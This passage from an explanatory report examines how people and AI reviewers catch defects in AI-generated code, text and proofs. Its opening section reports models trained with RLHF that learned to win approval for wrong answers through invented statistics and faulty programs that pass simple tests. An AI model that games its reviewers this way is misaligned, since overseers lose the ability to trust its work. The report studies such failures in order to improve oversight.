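| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All verdicts that were mistaken, before | After | Reviewers who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
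| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 71% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 76% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 90% |

After RLHF, the models had barely improved at either task, but people approved of their answers more often. Reviewers tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. The result for programs is the least certain because it comes from only ten people.

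Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer might start by arguing for one option and end up arguing for the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its faulty programs also became harder to read, so reviewers relied on tests instead of following the logic. Some of these programs passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test.

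By the formula for nominal teams, it would take two reviewers after RLHF to catch as many faulty programs as one caught before, and three to catch as many wrong answers in the first row. In practice it would probably take more, because this kind of training should make reviewers more likely to miss the same errors. A faulty program that has adapted to the simple tests most people write will also get past a second reviewer who writes simple tests. A reviewer who tries very large numbers or unusual inputs is a much better addition.

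A majority vote would catch fewer wrong answers than a single reviewer. Each question had only two possible answers, so a reviewer guessing at random would have accepted half of the wrong ones. After the model was trained with RLHF, reviewers accepted about two thirds. If each reviewer independently rejects a wrong answer 35% of the time, a majority of three rejects it only 28% of the time.

These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and built on systems from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that people review today. The experiment's design also made the effect on programs more likely. In a pilot, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitates a hurried reviewer fairly well, and the test results matched people's verdicts almost as well as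 two people's verdicts matched each other. But it also ensures that the reward doesn't depend on anything a hurried reviewer would overlook.

When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models did improve, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the problem comes from rewarding approval that is easy to win, and it should be smaller in a coding model trained mostly against thorough tests. It is less clear how developers could do the same for work with no decisive test, such as a system design or a legal opinion. Human approval may be the only reward available for such work, and it comes from the same sort of people who will later review it.

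Wen and colleagues did not vary their reviewers' ability, but say that future work should. Experts might resist these errors better, or they might be just as vulnerable to a model trained on experts' approval.

### People disagree about what counts as an error

Programs can at least fail a test. With AI-written text, reviewers often can't agree on where the errors are.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked people to check weather forecasts, phone descriptions, football match reports and other short texts that AI models had written from data. Reviewers highlighted each error they found and classified it as one of six types, including statements that contradicted the data, could not be checked against it, or were misleading. The researchers recruited only native English speakers with strong records on the recruitment site, trained them with a tutorial and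 then tested them on five texts. Of 230 candidates, 50 passed.

The researchers later went back over 108 of the errors that the chosen reviewers had marked:

| Verdict on the marked error | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Wrong label | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Only 45% of the reviewers' marks were fully correct. Others identified a real problem but gave it the wrong label, such as "misleading" instead of "contradictory", and some were partly correct. If we count both groups as genuine, 65% of the marks pointed to a real problem and 29% were false alarms.

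The researchers' own verdicts are not fully reliable either. Seven of them had independently marked the same 12 texts, and although they had written the instructions, their average agreement was an F-score of only 0.44. A score of 1 would mean that two people had highlighted the same words with the same labels, and 0 that their marks had nothing in common. A different researcher might have accepted some of the 31 "incorrect" marks.

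Agreement was even lower in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), which studied one-sentence advertisements that an AI model wrote from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. The researchers recruited 124 people online and had two of them check each of 496 advertisements. When both the marked words and the type of error had to match, agreement was 0.11 for short descriptions and 0.20 for long ones. When only the words had to match, it was 0.28 and 0.34.

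Each person also received two advertisements with planted errors that were meant to be obvious. One described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of people passed both checks, despite a bonus for doing so. Many of those who failed marked too much text as wrong. The researchers suspect that when people couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description, they assumed the AI had made it up.

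Experts at the company then examined 60 of the marked errors, 20 of each type. They judged that 32 were not errors, 13 were errors that customers were unlikely to complain about, 13 might lead to complaints, and two were serious enough that a customer would probably ask for compensation. The exercise had cost almost £800. Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that online workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and subjective judgements.

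For an earlier data set on the same kind of advertisement, Schmidtová and colleagues took the opposite approach and had 30 people give a simple verdict on each of 120 texts. After they removed everyone who missed one very prominent error, each text still had 19 to 22 verdicts. People often disagreed, so the researchers scored each text by the share who saw an error instead of forcing a decision on whether it contained one. An organisation could use such scores to decide which texts an expert should look at first, but it would have to pay for 30 readings of each sentence.

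### What a second reviewer adds when overlap is low

Two reviewers with little overlap may be finding different real errors, or they may be raising different false alarms. The amount of overlap doesn't reveal which. Imagine that each of two reviewers marks ten passages, that five of each person's marks are real errors, and that they have three marks in common:

| | Pooled list | Real errors on it | False alarms on it | Real errors added by the second reviewer | False alarms added |
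|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three shared marks are all real | 17 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| The three shared marks are all false | 17 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

In both cases the second reviewer adds some coverage and some false alarms, but the trade-off is much better in the second case. Acting only on errors that both people marked would work reasonably well in the first case, where it removes every false alarm and keeps three of the seven real errors. In the second case it would keep three false alarms and no real errors. Two reviewers can easily raise the same false alarm if an advertisement is accurate but the supporting sentence is at the bottom of a long description, where neither finds it.

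Capture-recapture can't tell the two cases apart either, because it gives the same estimate of about 33 errors for both.

An organisation can decide whether to add reviewers by having someone reliable check a sample of the marks, as the hotel experts did. If most of the marks that only one person made are real, adding reviewers and pooling everything they find is worthwhile. If most are false, the organisation should first improve its instructions or its choice of people. At trivago, slightly more than half of the checked marks were false, so a third reviewer of the same kind would probably have added too little information to justify the extra work.

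Even a check like that covers only what reviewers marked. Neither study measured how many errors every reviewer missed, so neither shows what share of all errors reviewers caught. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty is due to AI. Reviewers at Lucent rarely found the same defects either, and most of what they reported wasn't a defect. The hotel advertisements were meant to be flattering and vague, which would make it hard to agree on errors regardless of who wrote them.

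None of these three studies separates the effect of having more reviewers from the effect of having better ones. Kasner and colleagues selected their reviewers with a test but did not compare them with the 180 candidates who failed. Schmidtová and colleagues used two reviewers for one data set and 30 for another, but the two groups did different tasks. A direct experiment would give the same AI-generated work, with known defects, to one expert, to several generalists with the same total time, and to a group of both. It would also include some human-written work for comparison.

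### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI made 722 manuscripts by an internal model available for anyone to check. They reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

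OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and replacing an outdated reference. A spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, corrects errors where it can and withdraws papers where it can't.

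The discovery of a fatal error within a day supports Linus's law only if an outside reader found the error. If OpenAI's own staff or one of its models did, publication may have had little to do with it. The three withdrawals also don't show the yield of review, because readers can't have worked through 722 research papers in a day, and a paper that wasn't withdrawn may be correct or simply unread. The withdrawals count as one find rather than three, because a single mistake in one paper led to the withdrawal of the other two.

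Making the papers public didn't guarantee willing readers, either. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect the subject from AI complained that nobody had asked for this work, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, reposted its statement. Few people are well qualified to check a paper in an obscure branch of geometry, and those who are have their own research to do.

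For many of the papers, a computer can do most of the checking. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean prevented such errors in the others, because a single mistake placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a paper without it. A better reason for confidence is that Lean rejects any proof in which a step fails.

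Lean verifies the theorem that the code states, but a person still has to confirm that this is the theorem in the paper. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, around 38 of 290 results with Lean code had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and some of the code was probably unfinished when the papers went out. But a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that a machine had checked its main result.

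Xena describes tests that can rule out such problems, and noted in November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers. Comparing two statements of a theorem takes far less time than refereeing a long proof, so many more people could help. They would still need to know Lean and understand the paper's definitions, because a theorem about a slightly different object can look right to someone who doesn't.

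## Does adding AI reviewers widen the pool?

Few people are both qualified and willing to check an obscure proof, but an AI reviewer is available to read anything at any time. Adding AI reviewers widens the pool only if they find defects that people would have missed. If several AI reviewers all find the same defects, adding them has the same effect as adding one.

### Defects that people missed

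The most direct comparison comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the journIs' reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms. They then had three AI models, since overtaken by newer ones, review the same manuscripts, with each model raising up to five criticisms per manuscript. Forty-five scientists from the relevant fields spent 469 hours judging all 2,960 criticisms.

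| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards. The human reviewers may have lowered their share by listing minor points, since their reviews averaged about nine criticisms and the AI reviews about four.

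About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had not been raised by any of the paper's human reviewers. The scientists judged 82% of these new criticisms correct, and 48% correct, significant and well supported. At four criticisms per review, an AI reviewer added about one new criticism per paper, and one that met all three standards for every two papers. Another human reviewer would probably have added more, because people wrote longer reviews and only 26% of one person's criticisms also appeared in another's review.

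Some of the new criticisms came from reading code. About three quarters of the papers came with source code, and in 28 comments the scientists praised AI reviewers for inspecting it. One paper used a neural network to calculate how electrons behave in solids. GPT-5.2 noticed that the paper described a central step inconsistently and that the program could run it in more than one way, so readers couldn't tell which version had produced the results. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who judged the criticism was impressed, and admitted to not usually reading the code because it takes so long. AI reviewers also found bugs in other papers' programs.

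A person with enough time could presumably have found many of these errors, but AI reviewers can still widen the pool by reading what nobody else reads. OpenSSL lacked reviewers who did this before Heartbleed.

AI reviewers also raised false alarms that careful people rarely raise. In 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation for it. Scientists complained even more often that AI reviewers were unfamiliar with what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 requested that a particle physics paper include details that researchers at CERN usually keep internal.

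### Concerns that AI reviewers missed

A much less favourable result comes from *agent instruction files*, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files in 446 pull requests. They gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the rest of each project, and counted how many of the human concerns each one also raised:

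| AI reviewer | Human concerns it also raised |
|---|---|
| OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex, running GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |
| All three together | 6.9% |

The measure is strict because a concern counted only if the judges could quote a passage from the AI review that raised the same concern and took the same side. An AI reviewer that found only real errors that nobody had mentioned would have scored zero. A second person would probably have scored far below 100% too, given how little human reviewers overlapped at Lucent and in Kim and colleagues' data. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is specific to AI.

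Instruction files also differ from code in that no test can settle whether a rule is needed. A third of the human reviewers' concerns were that the file left something out, and many others were that a rule was trivial or shouldn't exist. People who work on the project can judge much better whether a rule belongs in the file. The AI reviewers together raised one of the 146 complaints about trivial content.

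But the AI reviewers raised none of the 38 concerns about things that didn't exist in the project, such as an invented directory, even though they had the project's files and could have checked. Codex scored worst, partly because about a third of its reviews were very short dismissals.

AI reviewers do much better on code. On the c-CRAB benchmark, which Yang and colleagues cite, single tools recovered 20% to 32% of the known issues and four tools together recovered 41.5%. The instruction-file result is therefore good evidence that AI reviewers can't replace people who know a project's requirements, but a poor guide to how many defects they find in code.

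### Patches that pass the tests

Coding agents usually test their work before submitting it, so many of the defects that reach a reviewer are ones the tests didn't catch. A *plausible-but-wrong patch* is a code change that passes the available tests but contains a defect. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined how often AI reviewers accept such patches.

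The researchers took 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for coding agents, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong. Of these, 52 failed a stricter set of tests, and the other three mishandled inputs that Django's official fix handled correctly. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch. They could read the original problem report and the code and run their own tests, but could not use the internet. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it gives a verdict.

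| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
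| Haiku | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that rate, accepting only the patches that Opus approves at medium effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. That improvement is worth ten cents, but 9% of the accepted patches would still be wrong, and someone else would have to catch them.

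The true miss rate may be lower. The stricter tests are based on the fix that Django's developers adopted, so a patch can fail them by behaving differently from that fix in ways the problem report never ruled out. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each report required the behaviour the patch lacked. It judged that the report did for 6 patches and did not for 32, and it was unsure about 14. Without the 32, the nine settings accepted between 35% and 74% of the remaining wrong patches. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of the 6 patches that lacked behaviour judged to be required. However, six patches are far too few to estimate a rate, and no person checked the model's classification.

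The AI reviewers' comments also identified more defects than their verdicts did. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments described the defect that made it wrong. A person who read the comments could have caught some of these errors, but an automatic system that acted only on the verdict would have missed them all.

Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI reviewer check coding agents' changes before the agents submit them, and Hanling Zhang is also a member of the project. Their interest in AI review probably did not shape the main result, because that result makes AI review look unreliable. It matters more for the doubt about the 32 patches, because that doubt makes the AI reviewers look better. The researchers had planned to settle the question about the patches before any reviews took place, but they did so only after they had Opus's results.

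Shen and colleagues did not have people review the same patches. Human reviewers might have accepted just as many, or they might have rejected exactly the ones the AI reviewers accepted. An AI reviewer's usefulness alongside a person would be very different in these two cases.

### Is a second AI reviewer worth adding?

Asking the same model again seems to help very little. Opus at high effort reviewed 20 of the patches a second time and never changed its verdict, though with such a small sample, the true rate of change could be as high as 16%.

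A different model from the same company helped somewhat. This table compares Opus at medium effort with Haiku at high effort on the 55 wrong patches:

| | Haiku rejected it | Haiku accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus rejected it | 22 | 7 |
| Opus accepted it | 5 | 21 |

Together, the AI reviewers rejected 34 of the wrong patches (62%), compared with 53% for Opus alone. If they had missed patches independently, they would have rejected about 42.

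Haiku still caught the five additional wrong patches cheaply. Having it review all 90 patches cost about 70 cents, or 14 cents for each of the five. Raising Opus from medium to high effort cost $2.30 and caught only one more wrong patch, but it added no false alarms, while Haiku could have added up to four. Raising Opus from low to medium effort was the best step, because it caught 11 more wrong patches with no additional false alarms. On these figures, an organisation should make sure that its first AI reviewer is set to a high enough effort level before it adds a second.

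The three AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study were models from different companies, but they often repeated each other. When the researchers paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. This exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter, and one shared criticism makes up a larger share of the pairs when the lists are short. A fairer measure is how many more of the human criticisms were raised when AI reviewers were added. One AI reviewer raised 27% of them and all three together raised 46%, compared with the 61% they would have reached if their misses had been independent.

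A small experiment shows what a different model can contribute. Zietsman (2026) planted one error in each of five short programs. Each error broke a rule of some industry that a reader could not easily work out from the code. Four AI reviewers, none of which knew the rules from the instructions, examined each program five times:

| Program | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
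| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations, the model either always found the error or never did, so repeating a review was almost useless. The models seem to have either known a rule or not known it, much like Nielsen's telephone specialists and novices.

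The four AI reviewers together found four errors, the same number as Gemini alone. A team that could use only one would have done best with Gemini, but nobody could have known that beforehand. A majority vote would have rejected Gemini's finding that the program had swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews confidently gave the swapped figures as the official ones.

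No combination of these models would have caught the error in the medical program, but a professional medical coder might have. Writing the rule down would probably have helped too. In an earlier trial, the program descriptions accidentally stated the rules, which gave Claude something to compare the code with.

Five errors are too few to measure how much a panel adds. Zietsman also deliberately chose obscure rules after Claude had found all five textbook errors in the first trial. Amazon Q runs on an Anthropic model, so only three companies' models took part.

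*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) reports a larger gain. On five items from Kwon's own project, one AI reviewer found 57% of the defects and a panel of three found 84%. Kwon gave the three reviewers different personas and ran them in separate sessions, but they may have been the same model. The gain is plausible, since three independent reviewers who each found 57% of the defects would together find 92%. But results from five items can easily change on a repeat test, as another experiment in the same paper shows.

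In that experiment, Kwon compared a detailed review procedure with a short request to find defects. At first, reviews using the procedure fully identified two of eight known defects, and those using the short request identified none. When Kwon repeated the comparison three times in separate sessions with blind scoring, the totals were 6 out of 24 with the procedure and 5 out of 24 with the short request.

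A later test of 184 reviews again compared the procedure with a one-sentence request, and also compared a large model with a small one. Models given the procedure found no more defects than models given the one-sentence request, much as checklists added little to Braz and colleagues' short instruction. The share of defects fully identified was about 17 percentage points higher for the large model than for the small one, but when partial matches counted, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

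Neither approach in Kwon's first experiment found three defects that a human quality engineer had noticed in a document. The document broke off partway through, was inconsistently formatted, and contained placeholders where there should have been working commands. The AI reviewers missed all three again in every repetition. They had concentrated on security and on whether things would run correctly, so a person who looked for other problems added more than another AI reviewer with the same focus.

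### Do different models make different errors?

Larger studies have measured how often models share errors, though mostly on questions with known answers rather than on code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This was more common among models that had more in common, and also among more accurate models. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection between the models.

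*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found some overlap between the errors of GPT-4.1 and Claude models. All four models it compared were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again, so an organisation could not have identified these errors by checking whether a model's answers varied. The sample is small, and the researchers treated the comparison as exploratory.

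Agreement among many models is more reassuring than agreement among a few, but many models can still agree on a wrong answer. On one language task in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine AI judges from seven model families all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9% of those.

The judges' disagreements could be valuable to someone able to check who is right. The majority was right on 72% of the questions, while at least one judge was right on 95%. Some of that difference is luck, because nine judges were choosing among only three possible answers. The difference still suggests that, as with human reviewers, pooling AI reviewers' findings and testing each one would catch much more than taking a vote.

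Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families avoids shared errors. They had 15 openly available models judge true and false statements, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within a family (8.4%).

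Two models can accept the same false statement simply because both make many mistakes. If each accepts 30% of false statements, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering each model's error rate to 25% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it further, to 13.0%. Adding a weak reviewer from another company may therefore help less than adding a strong one from the same company. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so an organisation would learn more from testing particular pairs on its own work than from checking which companies made the models.

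Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both label "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, they must share an error. But if both label only the false statement as true, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Like capture-recapture, the method can badly underestimate the number of errors that every reviewer missed.

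At nearly half of the organisations in LeadDev's survey, AI agents check their own work. An AI reviewer may be especially unsuited to this because it shares whatever blind spots produced the error, and because AI judges prefer text they wrote themselves, according to earlier research that Gorbett and colleagues cite.

### Do people look beyond an AI review?

An AI reviewer could also change what the human reviewers find. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and only about a quarter to a third were defects in the sense used here. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs: one from scratch, one starting from a GPT-4 review, and one starting from a review that listed every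 planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but presented them as AI-generated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code with at least one comment | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already covered 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had read the code as carefully as they did without an AI review, and tended to find different problems from GPT-4, the final reviews should have covered about 71%. Instead, the final reviews covered no more than developers found alone. Developers kept most of what GPT-4 reported and added little that was both new and important. They also saved no time, because they had to check GPT-4's comments against the code.

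With so few reviews, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Its statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's review having changed a developer's chance of finding a planted problem from 50% to anywhere between about 33% and 66%. Even 66% is below 71%, but some shortfall would be expected if people and GPT-4 noticed the same easy problems.

The narrower range of lines is more worrying for an organisation that has several people review each change. Without an AI review, developers commented on different parts of a program from one another, but when they started from GPT-4's review, they tended to stay near the lines it had flagged. Showing everyone the same AI review could therefore make them more likely to miss the same errors, and the organisation would lose some of the benefit of having several people review the change.

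A stronger AI reviewer makes this less harmful on average, judging by the 100% in the last column, but not for the defects it misses. There were still many of these in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and an organisation needs people to find them by looking elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after a person has submitted their own comments. They didn't test this, but it would keep the two readings separate, as in a nominal team.

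Records from ordinary work suggest that people don't stop reviewing when an AI reviewer is added. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no significant fall in human comments per pull request after the change. This is only mildly reassuring, because the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment also reported many problems, but not more of the important ones.

Developers may resist waiting for the AI review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to see the AI review first rather than ask for help as they went along. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment did not measure how many defects they found.

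## How should human review of AI-generated work be staffed?

AI reviewers can read everything, but people's time is limited. Houck cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code. That is 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, so 120 hours of review a week would take 43 developers. An organisation therefore has to decide which items people review and who reviews them.

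### Sorting the work and choosing reviewers

The first step is to sort items by how much harm a defect could do and how hard it would be to spot. An error in how a bank rounds interest may be both harmful and hard to spot, while a misspelt heading is neither. AI-written code tends to look equally tidy whether or not it is right, so it is safer to sort changes by what they do, such as moving money, checking permissions or handling input from strangers. *Agentic Code Quality* recommends also considering the evidence that a change works and the track record behind it. However, a clean record means little if nobody examined the earlier changes closely.

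For each risky item, the organisation should then list what a reviewer would need to know to spot an error. For the bank-transfer function, that includes the fee rules and how attackers use negative amounts. This list is a better guide to choosing a reviewer than seniority, which predicted little in the studies of experts.

A second reviewer should be likely to miss different things than the first, because they have a different background or a different assignment, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

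The developer who directed the AI agent should not count as one of the reviewers. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* argues that this person knows the context well but isn't independent, because they took part in creating the work. *SCOPE*, a proposed review model for agent-written code, separates the developer's review from an independent person's. It has up to four stages, including these two and a review by an agent, and changes that need more oversight go through more stages.

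### Separate readings and one person in charge

Reviewers should record their findings before they see each other's comments or an AI review. They can compare notes afterwards, which helps remove false alarms. But in meetings, reviewers tend to drop defects that only one person noticed, so somebody should check each of those findings instead of putting it to a vote.

Reviewers should also report what they can't follow. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, responds to an argument that AI agents can take over every function of code review. Allspaw holds that an experienced engineer's confusion about a change is a finding, because it means the code is too complex or its purpose unclear, and that an AI reviewer doesn't give this signal because it can process any code. Whether or not this is true of AI reviewers, a team that measures reviewers by the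 defects they report will discourage them from asking questions.

One named person should be responsible for each item. This counters diffusion of responsibility and gives someone the job of deciding what to do about reviewers' concerns. At OpenSSL and PHP, some concerns were not acted on because people could not agree on a fix. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, no longer advises people to read every line of AI-generated code, but maintains that every change needs a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it.

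A reviewer can't make up for an author who has checked nothing. *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* describes reviewers who feel exploited because they are the first to seriously try to understand a change. Requiring authors to show how they tested their work would leave reviewers more time to look for errors that authors can't see.

### How many reports should it take?

The organisation also needs to decide how many reviewers must report a problem before anyone acts on it. In the earlier panel of five, each reviewer detects a defect 30% of the time and flags a correct passage 10% of the time. If they read a document with ten defects and fifty correct passages, a passage reported by exactly one of them has an 18% chance of being defective, compared with 54% for a passage reported by two or more.

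If checking a report takes half an hour, checking the reports made by only one reviewer takes about 2.8 hours for each real defect found. That is worthwhile whenever a missed defect would take more than 2.8 hours to deal with later, as an error in a bank's payment code surely would. Requiring a second reviewer to report the same defect makes more sense when there is no quick check and acting on a false alarm would waste a lot of work, such as redesigning a system. Even then, a specialist's lone report deserves more weight than a generalist's.

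### Dividing 120 hours

Suppose an organisation has 60 AI-written changes with one defect each, 12 of them hard to find, and enough money for 120 hours of a generalist's time. Each review takes an hour, and a specialist costs twice as much as a generalist. As in the earlier example, a generalist finds an easy defect 60% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, while a specialist finds them 70% and 40% of the time. All five of these plans use the whole budget:

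| Plan | Easy defects found (of 48) | Hard defects found (of 12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two generalists on everything | 40.3 | 1.2 | 41.5 |
| B. One specialist on everything | 33.6 | 4.8 | 38.4 |
| C. One generalist on everything, plus a specialist on the 12 hard changes and a second generalist on 36 easy ones | 37.4 | 5.2 | 42.6 |
| D. Two generalists on the easy changes, one specialist alone on the hard ones | 40.3 | 4.8 | 45.1 |
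| E. Two specialists on the hard changes, one generalist on the easy ones and a second on 24 of them | 34.6 | 7.7 | 42.2 |

Plan C finds slightly more defects than having two generalists read everything, and more than four times as many hard ones. Plan D finds even more defects because it moves generalists' time from hard changes to second readings of easy ones. In plan C, generalists spend 12 hours on the hard changes and add only 0.4 of a defect to what the specialist finds, while 12 hours of second readings on easy changes find 2.9. Plan C still has a practical advantage, since the first generalist can pick out the changes that need a specialist, whereas plan D requires someone to identify them before anybody has read them.

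Plan E moves 24 hours from second readings of easy changes to a second specialist on the hard ones. It catches 5.8 fewer easy defects and 2.9 more hard ones than plan D, so it is the better plan if missing a hard defect is more than twice as bad as missing an easy one.

In practice most changes would contain no defect. If one in ten contained one, regardless of difficulty, all these figures would be a tenth as large and the plans would rank the same. But plan D would then find only 4.5 defects in 120 hours, or about one every 27 hours, and the organisation might decide to spend less on reviewing the easy changes.

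The table also assumes that generalists miss easy defects independently. If a plausible explanation from the AI system misleads both generalists, so that the second adds only half as much as the formula predicts, plan A finds 35.4 defects, fewer than the lone specialist. Plan D finds 39.4 and still comes first. The budget also leaves out the time needed to sort false alarms, which counts against plan A because it involves 120 separate readings, compared with 60 for plan B.

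### When the risk is judged badly

Plans C, D and E depend on knowing which changes are hard. Suppose the organisation picks 12 changes for special treatment, but only six of them are hard, or it does no better than picking at random, in which case 2.4 of them are hard on average. The table shows the total number of defects found, with the hard ones in brackets:

| Plan | All 12 picks are hard | 6 are hard | Picked at random |
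|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two generalists on everything | 41.5 (1.2) | 41.5 (1.2) | 41.5 (1.2) |
| B. One specialist on everything | 38.4 (4.8) | 38.4 (4.8) | 38.4 (4.8) |
| C. Generalist on everything, specialist on picks | 42.6 (5.2) | 41.1 (3.1) | 40.3 (1.9) |
| D. Specialist alone on picks | 45.1 (4.8) | 42.5 (3.0) | 40.9 (1.9) |
| E. Two specialists on picks | 42.2 (7.7) | 40.0 (4.3) | 38.6 (2.2) |

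When half of the picks are right, plan D still finds the most defects in total, but having one specialist read everything now finds the most hard ones. When the picks are random, sorting doesn't help. Having two generalists read everything then finds the most defects in total, and having one specialist read everything is better only if a hard defect does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as an easy one.

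An organisation should spread its specialists across many changes if it can't tell which ones are hard to review and would suffer badly from a hard-to-find defect. It can check how well it sorts changes by having a specialist review a random sample of those it classed as easy.

### Letting AI reviewers choose what people read

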